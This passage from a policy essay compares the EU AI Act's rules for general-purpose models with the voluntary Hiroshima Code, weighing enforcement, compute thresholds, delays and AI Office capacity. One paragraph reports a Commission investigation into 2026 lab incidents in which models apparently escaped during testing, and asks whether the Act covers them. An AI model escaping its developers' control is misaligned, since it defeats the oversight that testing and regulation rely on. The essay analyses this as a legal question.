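A legal requirement isn't enough by itself, though. The training-data summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues could not find in January 2026 were already mandatory, but nobody could yet fine a company for leaving them out. This suggests that a binding law's effect comes mostly from the power to check compliance and punish violations, and that without this power it may achieve little more than a voluntary code.

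Bertuzzi records the industry's complaint that the Act makes companies spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. That is surely true to some extent, but the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a training run at the higher threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $14 million in computing alone. A run at the lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> costs about $140,000, which a small company could manage. Such a company has only the documentation and copyright duties, and can avoid half of them with an open licence.

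Critics often object to a different part of the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation and excessive demands in the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. That criticism doesn't carry over to the rules for models, which are separate.

A stronger argument about cost concerns companies that operate in many countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report with funding from Google's charitable arm, describes firms that no longer know which of the many AI rules and standards to follow. The EU's Act adds to that problem worldwide, even though it spares companies 27 different national laws within Europe.

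More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first day on which it could fine a model provider. Some of the Act's other rules will apply even later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time.

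This objection has the best evidence behind it. A government that had waited for the AI Act would have had no rules or guidance to give developers in 2023. But this supports having a voluntary code in the meantime, not relying on one instead of legislation.

Bertuzzi expects that users in Europe may also get some advanced models a few weeks later than users elsewhere, while companies finish their compliance work. For most people this delay is a minor inconvenience, and it serves the law's purpose if the company uses the time to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

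**Rigidity.** The computing threshold shows how a precise rule can become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the threshold as a product of 2023 and reports that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in late July.

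Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, so the law itself is not the reason it has stayed the same. Keeping it may be reasonable, because a higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer among the best but may be just as able to help someone make a weapon.

The Hiroshima Code also appears to have been updated less readily than the binding EU Act, although one would expect soft law to be easier to change. The G7 described the code as a "living document" that it would update as necessary (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Its 11 actions do not appear to have changed since October 2023, although the OECD has rewritten its questionnaire. The EU amended its Act within about eight months of the Commission's proposal to do so. Whether a text changes seems to depend on how much pressure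 there is to change it, and a text with no penalties creates little pressure.

The Commission's investigation of the 2026 break-ins has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies to an experimental model.

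The Commission can argue that a provider must address dangers that arise while testing a model it later releases in the EU, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. This argument is weaker for an experimental model that the company never offers in the EU. It might still succeed if the company used the model internally to provide its commercial services, which can count as placing it on the market. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Hiroshima Code is broader than the Act on this point because it covers development without exceptions.

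The AI Office's capacity is another limit. It competes with private companies for scarce AI experts, and plans to rely partly on its scientific panel and on specialised safety firms. In an open letter described by Uuk, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They are right that the EU needs skilled people to make good use of its power to inspect models.

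The Office must also choose which risks to inspect for. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Office should not devote all its resources to hacking and loss of control, and that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". Discrimination and threats to privacy are less dramatic but also fall under the Act. Because the Office has limited staff, any choice will leave some legal duties close to voluntary in practice.

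Finally, most of the providers are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's other digital rules. A threat of tariffs could make the Commission hesitate to impose a fine that the law allows, and a company weighing the risk of a €600 million fine will take that into account.
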